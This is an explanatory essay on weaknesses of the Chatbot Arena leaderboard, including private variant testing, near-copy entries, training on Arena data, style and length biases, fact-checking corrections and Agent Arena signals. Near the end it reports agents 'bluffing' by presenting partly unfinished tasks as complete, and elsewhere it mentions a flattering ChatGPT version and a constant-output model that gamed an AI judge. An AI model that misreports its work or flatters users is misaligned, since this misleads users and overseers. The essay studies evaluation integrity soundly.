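On 31 January 2025, a private Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same share on 28 February. The highest daily share for any model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, was 3.4%. These peaks come from small samples, and taking each developer's highest day is another case of picking the best of several noisy numbers. Google had many more models in the data than the Allen Institute, so it had more chances to get a high share by luck. But luck can't explain a tenfold difference, because a model that Arena showed in 10% of battles would practically never appear in 34% of a sample of 150.

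Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This should distort the scores little, because Arena's weighting corrects for it. But it gives some developers more precise scores and far more user prompts, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%.

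The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own, 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The lower figure covers only models under fully open-source licences. Singh and colleagues reported a separate share of 29.7% for open-weight models, which people can download under more restrictive terms. The two shares add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

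Retiring models affects the scores more directly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by the spring of 2025, while Arena's official list of retired models contained 47. They call the 205 "silently deprecated", although some must also be on the official list, since the two numbers add up to more than 243. Arena had retired about 88% of the open-weight models and 89% of the fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones.

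A retired model's old battles stay in the calculation, which can distort the scores of models still competing. The researchers simulated this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D in 90% of battles on the first task but in only 20% on the second. Most prompts involve the first task early on and the second task later. If D stays, B starts losing to it and B's score falls. If Arena retires D halfway through, B's score reflects its early wins but not the losses it would have had later. Retiring D moved B and C up the ranking and A and D down.

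Arena's prompts have changed in a similar way. The non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but was retired before Russian prompts became common would have a score that understates how well it would do now. The researchers designed their example to show the effect clearly, but did not measure how much retirement has changed the real ranking. They also warn that removing too many models could split the network of comparisons into separate groups, but they don't show that this has happened.

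### Entering near-copies in public

A developer can also benefit from luck without private testing. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines developers who publicly enter several identical or nearly identical versions of a model. All the scores stay on the leaderboard, but the developer benefits because people mostly notice its highest-ranked model.

Each copy gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. It also adds a competitor, which slightly changes everyone's results and could hurt the developer's own models. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and enough votes, the extra chance outweighs this harm, as long as the copied model has a realistic chance of coming first and the developer isn't already sure to win. For example, if ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one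 developer enters five copies instead, there are 14 equal models, and the chance that one of its models comes first rises to 5/14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues estimated how much this could matter in practice by simulating new votes with between one and five extra copies of each model, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places with just one extra copy. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for programming, where each pair of models had at most about 30 votes. Models with many close rivals gained most, because a few extra points moved them past several competitors.

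These simulations assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model says, so they isolate the effect of limited votes. They don't show that any company has used the trick. They also rank models strictly by score, so a rise of seven places would be less impressive to a reader who checks the margins of error.

Under the proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer would also rank its own models. Arena would calculate scores as usual, then lower them where necessary so that no model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose Cohere had entered its two identical copies and ranked copy 1 first. If copy 1 scored 1,052 and copy 2 scored 1,069, copy 2 would drop to 1,052. If the scores were reversed, neither would change. Cohere's best score would always be copy 1's, so the second copy would not give it another chance at a high score, even if Arena did not know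 the models were identical.

The method depends on developers ranking their own models accurately. Hays and colleagues give the example of a company whose private model is slightly better than its downloadable one. The company can't win the overall leaderboard, but its downloadable model could win among downloadable models. If the company honestly ranks the private model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the downloadable model's score, so the company has a reason to rank the downloadable model first. A developer may also not know which of its models is better, and a wrong ranking would produce wrong scores however many people voted.

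The researchers suggest two modifications. Arena could apply the correction only where the models' margins of error overlap, so that enough votes would override a developer's mistake. Or it could make the correction separately within each leaderboard, which would remove the motive for misranking in the example. Neither would stop a developer from privately testing 27 variants and entering the one that voters like best. Hays and colleagues actually recommend private testing so that developers can learn how to rank their models, provided that Arena calculates the public scores from new votes only.

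### Preliminary scores and unlimited variants

On its page about the audit, Cohere asked that every submission be final, that developers disclose all their attempts, and that each developer test only a fixed number of private variants at a time, for example three. If all the scores were published, a variant could still win by luck, but readers could see that it was the best of 27 and discount its score.

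Arena still allows private testing, with some changes. Under its April 2026 policy, all developers can test as many variants before release as Arena's system can handle. A developer can withdraw an unreleased variant at any time, and Arena reports the results only to that developer. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so private variants could in principle take part in up to 80%. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

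Arena's main protection against lucky scores is to mark a newly released model's score as preliminary if the developer first tested the model anonymously. The label stays until Arena has collected enough new votes. In its reply to the audit, Arena said it planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The current rule applies to any model tested anonymously, but it sets no specific number of votes.

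How well this works depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Discarding them removes the luck from the score at once, whereas adding new votes to them only dilutes it. In the example with 27 identical models, the winner starts with 13 undeserved points from 3,000 votes, and would still have about 8 after 2,000 new votes if the old ones were kept. The policy does not commit Arena to discarding them. It also allows a private test to end after 1,000 votes, in which case the best of 27 identical models would start with about 22 undeserved points.

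A preliminary label is most useful on launch day, when companies announce their ranks and journalists report them, provided the announcements mention the label. It does not affect the larger gain from choosing among variants that really differ, and Arena does not intend it to. Under the same policy, Arena also shares conversations from the private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

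## Training on Arena data

Developers can use Arena's conversations to train their next model as well as to choose between finished ones. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example prompts paired with good answers. Using examples from Arena trains the model on the kind of request that Arena's visitors will later send it. A developer who also has the votes can use them to train a reward model. Singh and colleagues point out that the conversations are useful even to a developer who never trains on them directly. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a developer who noticed this could add Russian text from other sources to its training data.

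Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on the test set, where a model sees the actual questions in advance, from training on the test task, where it practises similar ones. Training on Arena data is closer to the second, which is like a pupil working through past exam papers. The pupil usually learns some of the subject, but may learn little beyond what the exam tests if the exam is narrow, and pupils without the past papers are at a disadvantage.

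### Who sees the prompts

By the audit's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena data and Google received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times the share of a group of academic and non-profit laboratories including the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

Singh and colleagues worked these shares out from the number of battles each developer's models had fought. Two developers can receive the same prompt, one for each model in the battle. The shares for proprietary, open-weight and open-source models add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of the places in battles. If so, and if Arena paired models at random, a developer with 20.4% of the places would see

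1 − (1 − 0.204)² ≈ 37%

of the prompts. The published percentages may therefore understate how much of Arena's traffic the largest developers see.

Access also depends on where a model runs. When Arena sends a prompt to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep the prompt, but it doesn't get the vote, which comes later. At the time of the audit, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers had to rely on public releases or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its models, including votes. Developers also receive more prompts when they test more private variants. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

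Old prompts are most useful to a developer if new ones resemble them. Singh and colleagues looked for repeated prompts in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. Counting prompts with nearly the same meaning raised the figure to 9%.

More than 90% of December's prompts were not repeated, so a developer can gain little by memorising answers. Some of the repeats were probably greetings, which are of little use for training.

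A developer probably gains more from knowing what Arena's visitors tend to ask. The visitors skew towards software developers, and they like puzzles, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so nobody could paste in a long contract and ask what was wrong with it. A company selling a chatbot to law firms could train it heavily for Arena without covering much of what its customers need.

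### One small model, three training mixes

Singh and colleagues measured how much Arena data helps by fine-tuning the same Cohere base model three times, changing only the mix of training examples. A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering requests. This one was small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

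The researchers then compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on a test called ArenaHard. They also gave all three models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

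The audit describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. The model went from losing about three in four comparisons to winning about half. Most of the improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data.

ArenaHard is an automatic stand-in for Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built it from 200,000 Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. A language model scored each prompt by how many of seven desirable qualities it had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. The researchers discarded low-scoring prompts and topics, then took two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

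A language model judges the answers instead of human voters. It works out its own solution, then compares two answers on a five-point scale. It sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Li and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4, while Singh and colleagues used Llama for the comparison answers and GPT-4o as the judge.

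Arena objected that the 112% came from 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, and so could not support a claim about Arena itself. This is awkward for Arena, because its own founders helped to create ArenaHard and advertised a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. (Their main comparison, which used 20 leading models, gives a rank correlation of 93.2%.)

The objection is still a good one. Models that do well on Arena also tend to do well on ArenaHard, but that correlation doesn't show that a training change that raises one score will raise the other by the same amount. An AI judge may favour features that people care about less, or answers that resemble its own. ArenaHard also leaves out non-English prompts, which make up a large part of Arena's traffic.

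If human voters had produced the same win rates, the gain would be about 204 points by the Bradley-Terry formula, well above the estimated gap between the two versions of Maverick. Few people would expect a leading model to gain that much from more Arena conversations. The Cohere model initially handled this kind of request poorly, and some of its progress was probably the ordinary improvement that comes from training on similar requests.

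The researchers' description of their result as a lower bound is hard to accept for the same reason. They argue that they did not optimise the training and that large companies have much more data. Both points are fair, but a large company starts with a model that already answers such prompts well, so it has less to learn from them.

### What the MMLU scores can and can't show

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the gains on Arena do not carry over to other tasks. The scores do fall slightly, but the drop does not grow with the amount of Arena data. The model trained with 30% Arena data lost 2.1 points, while the one with 70% lost 0.6. If Arena data damaged knowledge, the model trained with more of it should have lost more points. Each mixture had only one training run, so the difference may be due to random variation in training.

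MMLU is also a poor test of what this training could improve. A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in its initial training, so 1,300 more steps on conversations are unlikely to add much. The model may have become better at conversation even if its MMLU score did not rise.

A more informative test would use open-ended requests from a different group of people. Li and colleagues had already built one by applying their method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If the three Cohere models improved as much on those 250 prompts as on ArenaHard, they would have learned from the Arena data to answer people better in general. If they improved only on ArenaHard, the case for overfitting (learning the peculiarities of one test) would be much stronger. Using human judges would make either result more convincing.

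The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on Arena data helps a small model with Arena-like prompts when an AI judge scores the responses, but only weak evidence that it doesn't help elsewhere.

### Is learning from voters a distortion?

Dominguez-Olmedo reports that Arena's organisers defend access to the data with the same argument they used for private testing, that it helps developers match what millions of people prefer. They also argue that a developer with less data could have used the same methods to collect more. Arena made a stronger claim in its published reply to the audit: "Any non-trivial boost in Arena score has to come from substantial model improvements."

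That claim is true if an improvement means any change that voters reliably prefer, but such a change may not make a model more accurate or more useful outside Arena. The contest can also be unfair even if the claim is true, because when two laboratories are equally good at building models, the one with more Arena conversations will tend to rank higher.

Dominguez-Olmedo doubts that limits on data collection would fix this, because developers would keep the data they already had and rich companies could pay for human preferences elsewhere. He proposes instead that Arena release all its data. Private data would then add little, and academic researchers would gain a rare resource. Every developer could train for Arena as much as they liked, and readers would have to decide how much they cared about a ranking of models that had all been trained for it.

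### A contest that need not settle

Developers may train for a leaderboard even if they would all prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game. Each developer has a model with a fixed underlying capability, θ, known to its rivals but not to the leaderboard's organiser. Each then chooses an amount e of extra training aimed at the test. Capability and extra training together determine the score, v(θ, e), and the scores determine the ranks. Developer i's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the extra training:

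U_i = R(rank of i) − c(e_i)

The researchers assume that extra training raises the score in this game but leaves capability unchanged, a question that Cohere's experiment left open. They also assume that stronger models score higher with equal training, that returns to training diminish, and that catching up with a stronger model gets no easier at higher scores.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Suppose A's model is slightly better than B's, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and B can overtake A with $1 million of extra training. If neither trains for the test, B has a reason to start. A then trains enough to regain the lead, B responds, and the costs climb until B would have to spend more than $10 million to retake first place. B then spends nothing. A can now stay first while spending less, so it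 cuts back, which gives B a reason to train again.

The proof generalises this. In any equilibrium, models must rank in order of capability, because a stronger model can reach a high score for less money than a weaker one. The developer in last place would waste any money it spent on training for the test, so it spends nothing. The developer just above it then stays ahead without spending anything, and the same reasoning applies to every developer up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains for the test. If any developer could overtake the one above it for less than the higher place is worth, no equilibrium exists.

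The paper's abstract states that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, but the theorem proves this only for "pure" strategies, where each developer chooses a fixed amount of training. It does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers vary their efforts at random. The proof also depends on how much a place on the leaderboard is worth, which the researchers assume rather than measure. Its condition on that value seems likely to hold near the top of Arena, where a few points separate several models and companies advertise their ranks.

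### Giving every model the same practice

The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, which Zhang and Hardt developed earlier with Dominguez-Olmedo. The organiser fine-tunes every submitted model on the same task data, then scores it. Because training has diminishing returns, a model already trained for the test gains little from the organiser's training, while one that wasn't catches up. Any further private training also improves the score less. With enough shared training, overtaking the model ranked just above takes more effort than the higher place is worth, so developers have no reason to train for the test and the ranking follows capability.

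Chen, Zhang and Hardt illustrate the effect with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using size as a stand-in for capability. They test the models on Winogrande, a test of common sense in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared training, a developer could change the ranking with 18 extra steps. After 3,000 shared steps, it would need at least 384,668. That figure comes from curves fitted to the training results, so its exact value means little, but the direction is clear. Much less shared training might be enough in practice. If the prize for a higher rank were worth 1,000 steps, the researchers estimate that about four shared steps would deter developers from trying to change the ranking, even for the pair of models whose order is hardest to stabilise.

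Unlike Winogrande, Arena has no correct answers. Fine-tuning every model on Arena votes would remove much of the advantage of having private data, but it would also push all of them towards whatever voters like. The final ranking would show which models are best at learning to please voters. If pleasing voters sometimes conflicts with being accurate, giving every model the same training would not remove that conflict.

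The organiser would also need to be able to train each model, and companies that keep their models private may refuse. Arena would be ranking specially tuned copies that the public couldn't use, as it did with Maverick. The researchers warn that the method costs money and makes it harder to distinguish what a model can do from how well it adapts.

Organisers may not need a separate training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version without one, which made rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agree more closely. This version doesn't solve the problem of access to private models.

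### Evidence from the 2026 leaderboards

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about training, that developers invest in real skills such as mathematics and programming. In the paper's game, developers care about their average win rate instead of their rank. A win rate changes gradually, so a tiny lead brings no sudden jump in reward. If returns to investment diminish fast enough, the game has a stable outcome.

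Developers optimising for the same leaderboard can still build different kinds of model. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer is four times as productive as the other at a different skill, and invests only in that skill. But if developers have similar strengths, the leaderboard can lead them to build similar models.

Raman and colleagues then examined data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed competitors, but kept their distinct strengths. More models clustered near the top, and usage spread across more developers.

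This is evidence that competition on Arena isn't turning every model into the same crowd-pleasing chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that the improvements are real. A higher score in Arena's mathematics category comes from votes, and a voter may not notice a wrong step in a proof. The spread of usage doesn't show whether a particular model that gained on Arena also improved elsewhere.

To show that a leading model had improved only on Arena, someone would have to train it with and without Arena data and compare the two versions on other tasks, as Cohere did with its small model. The companies that receive the most Arena data are best placed to do this.

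## What voters reward besides correct answers

A model trained to please Arena's voters learns their tastes, including some that have little to do with whether an answer is right. The best documented of these is a preference for long answers, which leaderboard designers also found in automated judges.

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a language model, instead of human voters, picks the better of two answers to the same request. This judge favoured long answers, so a developer could move up by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues produced a length-controlled version, which estimates how much the difference in length affected the judge's choices and removes that effect from the score.

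The correction dealt only with length. Zheng and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", which returned the same text whatever the prompt was, and it still scored near the top. No single text can be a good answer to every question, so the judge must have been responding to something other than usefulness. Human voters are much harder to fool in this way, because someone who asks for a pancake recipe will notice if the reply doesn't contain one.

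AI judges also have less dramatic biases. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. In September 2026 Arena announced that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. But people also tend to favour longer answers.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival to Arena built into a chat service, where registered users occasionally compare the model they are talking to with another. An answer 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its competitor won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates may differ partly because models that write more are also better, so a correction for length has to separate the effect of length from that of model quality.

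### Adding length to the Bradley-Terry formula

Arena's founders introduced a correction called style control in *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024). It adjusts for four features: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

For each battle, a computer measures how the two answers differ on each feature. For length, it calculates

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

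Dividing by the sum makes the length difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40. Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead divides the absolute gap by its standard deviation and then applies tanh, a function that flattens out, so that a very large gap counts only a little more than a large one.

LMSYS then normalises each difference to put the four features on comparable scales, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

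P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z₁ to z₄ are the normalised differences in style, and the weights γ₁ to γ₄ measure how strongly each feature affects votes. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary formula written with e in place of 10. LMSYS fits the strengths and weights to the votes together, using the same weights for every model. The fitted strengths are the style-controlled scores.

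The effect of length can be separated from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If Claude's longer answers win more often than its shorter ones against the same opponents, and other models show the same pattern, then length gets a positive weight. A model that usually writes long answers then has to win more often than their length would predict to get a high score.

| Feature | Weight, all four corrected | Equivalent in Arena points | Weight if length is left out |
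|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Converting to points requires assuming that LMSYS normalised in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation. Then, if two models are equally strong and one writes an answer one standard deviation longer, the longer answer should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, of the time. That is equivalent to a 43-point lead, enough to gain several places near the top of the table.

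Formatting matters much less than length. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once the correction includes length, because answers with many lists also tend to be long, and voters were mainly responding to the length.

### Which models moved

| Model | Rank without correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
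| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

After the correction, Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's xAI, fell from joint sixth to 18th. It had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was far better. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly when people's experience suggested the opposite. The correction lowered GPT-4o mini and raised Claude, as that experience would suggest.

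That agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the corrected ranking is right, since the designers knew which result would seem plausible. LMSYS also slightly overstated the changes. It wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but with both corrections the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts. Correcting for style mostly changed the order of the models below the leader, which stayed first in every version.

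Arena's main leaderboard still used the uncorrected scores in April 2025, when the experimental Maverick came second. By August 2025 the correction had apparently become the default. Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* on 26 August that the leaderboard for models with web search would go back to the uncorrected formula, because style affected votes differently there. The tracking site LLM Reference lists style control as the default view of the main text leaderboard in late October 2026.

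### When the extra length is useful

An answer may be longer because it contains more information. If a pupil asks why a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, an answer with the proof is longer than one that only confirms the fact, and most voters would be right to prefer it. Style control would still attribute part of the win to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example, in which writing out the reasoning makes a model's answer both longer and better.

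Suppose that model A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's and that A wins 60% of their battles. The ordinary formula puts A 70 points ahead. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, which leaves a lead of 27. If half of those 43 points came from voters valuing the content of the longer answers, a fair lead would be about 49 points, and style control would have wrongly removed about 22 points that reflected A's thoroughness.

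Short refusals cause a similar problem. When a model refuses a reasonable request, it usually does so in a sentence or two, and it usually loses because it didn't help. But the calculation counts this as a short answer losing to a long one, and raises the weight on length. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature for the formula, but they aren't among the four it chose.

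To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers could produce a padded and a tight version of the same answer, with the same information, and show them to randomly chosen voters. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Without such trials, the weights describe which answers win, but researchers can only guess why.

Arena's length correction reduces the reward for padding. A developer who adds empty paragraphs will win more votes, but Arena adjusts the score for the extra wins expected from longer answers. On average the two effects should roughly cancel, but not for every kind of prompt, because Arena uses a single weight for length. If voters enjoy length more in travel advice than in programming, developers can still gain by padding travel answers and shortening programming answers. Tastes also differ between people. When researchers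 calculated separate rankings for 115 active Arena users, the results differed greatly from the overall ranking.

Some features are much safer to correct for. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added both effects to the formula in the same way as length. Appearing on the left can't make an answer more accurate, so removing that effect discards no information about quality. Correcting for the company effect is less clearly safe, since a model that continues smoothly from the previous answer may be giving the user something of value.

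### Tone and waiting time

Style control can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured. In April 2025 the same team tested two more features, emojis and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model sorted answers by tone into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

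Very negative answers beat merely negative ones in 65% of battles, so voters didn't always prefer the nicer answer. Arena suspects that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where users want an insult.

The win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which model wrote each answer or how long it was. Once the formula included model strength, length and formatting, the weights for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.043 for negative ones, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emojis was almost zero. The emojis in the experimental Maverick's answers therefore probably did little to raise its score, although the model fell when the correction for tone and emojis was added to style control.

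The effect of tone on votes is also hard to separate from the effect of quality. LMArena's examples of negative tone include an answer to a puzzle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The model first lectures the user on unnecessary wording, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter may reject that answer because it is rude or because it is wrong, and the vote is the same either way.

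LMArena promised that it would soon extend the correction for tone to all categories. Its changelog, which begins in July 2025, doesn't mention this change, and the default view is still called style control, so developers may still gain from a warmer tone. If voters reward warmth, users who click thumbs-up on their own chatbot may do the same. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in 2025 contributed to a version of ChatGPT that flattered people.

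Scale AI found that users of its leaderboard were more likely to vote for answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

Correcting for waiting time can go too far. Some models can "think" by writing out reasoning before they answer, which takes extra time. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh. If the thinking improved the answers, the correction penalised the model for a delay that made its answers better. When Scale AI also corrected for length and formatting, the model dropped only one place.

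Each group's choice of which features to correct for also determines which model ranks first. Without corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Scale AI's ranking and GPT-5 Chat was second. With all the corrections, GPT-5 Chat led and Gemini was fourth, mainly because Gemini wrote longer answers. Neither ranking is simply the true one, since a reader who values detailed answers might reasonably use the uncorrected ranking.

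### Citations that don't support the claim

Voters can easily see an answer's length and tone, but they often have trouble spotting a false statement. Some of the features that make a statement look reliable can be added without making it true.

Search Arena is Arena's leaderboard for models that search the web and cite the pages they find. The researchers who studied its votes were concerned that users may give too much weight to the presence of citations, even when the cited pages don't support the claims. An unsupported citation can do more harm than a missing one, because a reader may look up a drug dose that has no source but not bother to check one that links to a medical journal.

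A correction for the number of citations, like the one for length, wouldn't solve this. Arena can't tell whether a link supports its claim without someone opening the page and checking, so the correction would also take credit away from models that cite their sources accurately.

Experienced raters can miss errors as well. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and report a worrying leniency towards factual errors. Because the flaws were invented, the experiment doesn't show how often Arena voters choose a false answer over a true one.

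Since July 2026, Arena has offered a more direct remedy, a ranking that combines votes with checks of factual claims. Arena had labelled more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. A claim counts as true if credible sources on the internet confirm it. By default, factual accuracy makes up 25% of the combined score and votes make up the rest.

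Arena expects that inaccurate models will be "essentially unable" to reach the top of this ranking, but that depends on how large their lead in votes is. If the combination works roughly like a weighted average, a model that is 30 points ahead on votes stays ahead until it is 90 points behind on accuracy. The checks also cover only what an answer contains, so an answer about chest pain can pass them by being entirely true, even if it leaves out the advice to call an ambulance.

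When the correction first appeared, readers had to turn it on in the leaderboard's filters, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*. A company announcing its rank on launch day has no reason to use the correction unless it improves the rank.

### What voters do notice

The votes still have some value. The founders' original study found that the crowd's choices agree well with those of expert raters, and other evidence also suggests that voters respond to real differences in ability.

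Search Arena compared an ordinary model without web search to models that could search, and the ordinary model did worse. A gap that clear would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Search Arena also tested a model with web search on the general text leaderboard, where it did about as well as ordinary models overall and better on requests to look up facts. It may have done slightly worse on tasks such as editing a text, but that difference could easily be chance. Voters therefore rewarded search when it helped and didn't favour it just for looking sophisticated.

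Similarly, in Scale AI's data, versions of Claude that spent extra time thinking beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easy ones. If people had been voting only for the appearance of thought, the thinking versions should have gained on easy prompts too. But hard prompts were rare. Only 4.0% of the prompts on the leaderboard called for reasoning and 12.4% were about programming, so a model much better at hard problems gained little in the overall ranking.

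Voters can more easily notice that an answer lacks today's football result than that a contract clause contains an error. Jung and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, conclude that voting rewards answers that seem helpful and does much less to enforce correctness, honesty and safety. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation in competition with Arena, has audited Arena votes and published a critique of them. Because Surge is a competitor, its critique is worth checking independently, and Arena has published enough conversations and votes for other raters to do so.

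Arena has tried to give more weight to informed votes. In November 2025 it introduced a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. People who can write such prompts are probably better than average at checking the answers, though they may still be asking because they don't know the answer.

In July 2026 Arena also moved partly back towards AlpacaEval's approach by introducing AutoEvals, ratings for new models that don't have enough human votes yet. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these ratings come from reward models built on millions of users' preferences. They will therefore reproduce voters' liking for length unless Arena corrects for it, and the reward models may have exploitable weaknesses of their own. Training on Arena's votes can also help a model climb its leaderboards. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had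 trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million votes together with explicit scoring rules, and that the model had reached second place on Arena's own image leaderboard.

### Agent Arena's signals

A vote between two answers makes less sense for an agent, a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps by running commands, searching the web and writing files. Comparing two finished programs, each thousands of lines long, would take a visitor hours. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, based on what happens when people use agents for their own work. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week, and the most common kind was writing code.

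Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and compares the results:

net improvement of model A = average result with A − average result across all models

If users approve 62% of the tasks given to model A and the average for all models is 55%, A's net improvement on that signal is 7 percentage points. Arena calculates this separately for each signal, of which there were five at launch, then averages the results. As in an A/B test, a model can't score well merely because skilled users choose it.

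| Signal | What counted as a good result at launch |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task was "approve" |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user praised the work more often than they complained |
| Steerability | The user corrected the agent and accepted the new attempt |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few further commands after one of its commands failed |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

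Charm can influence users' approval and praise even when models are randomly assigned. Random assignment can show that a model causes more praise than its competitors do, but not whether users were praising the program or the cheerful message that came with it. The approval figures also leave out users who give up in silence, which would make any model whose failures drive people away before they click look better than it is.

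An agent can also win approval by hiding a failure, because a user who believes the work is finished has good reason to click "approve". Arena found that agents given a task with several parts sometimes left one part incomplete but presented the whole task as finished, which it calls "bluffing".

The signals based on commands and tools are harder to influence through charm, because a polite description doesn't change whether a command failed. But each signal covers only one narrow part of the job, and its definition can reward the wrong thing, as Arena discovered within four months.

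The original steerability score measured only what happened after a correction. Suppose that in 100 turns one model makes 20 mistakes and fixes 15 when asked, while another makes four and fixes two. The first scores 75% and the second 50%, even though the first leaves five mistakes unfixed and the second leaves two. On 30 September 2026 Arena changed the signal to cover every turn it can judge, so that getting things right the first time counts.

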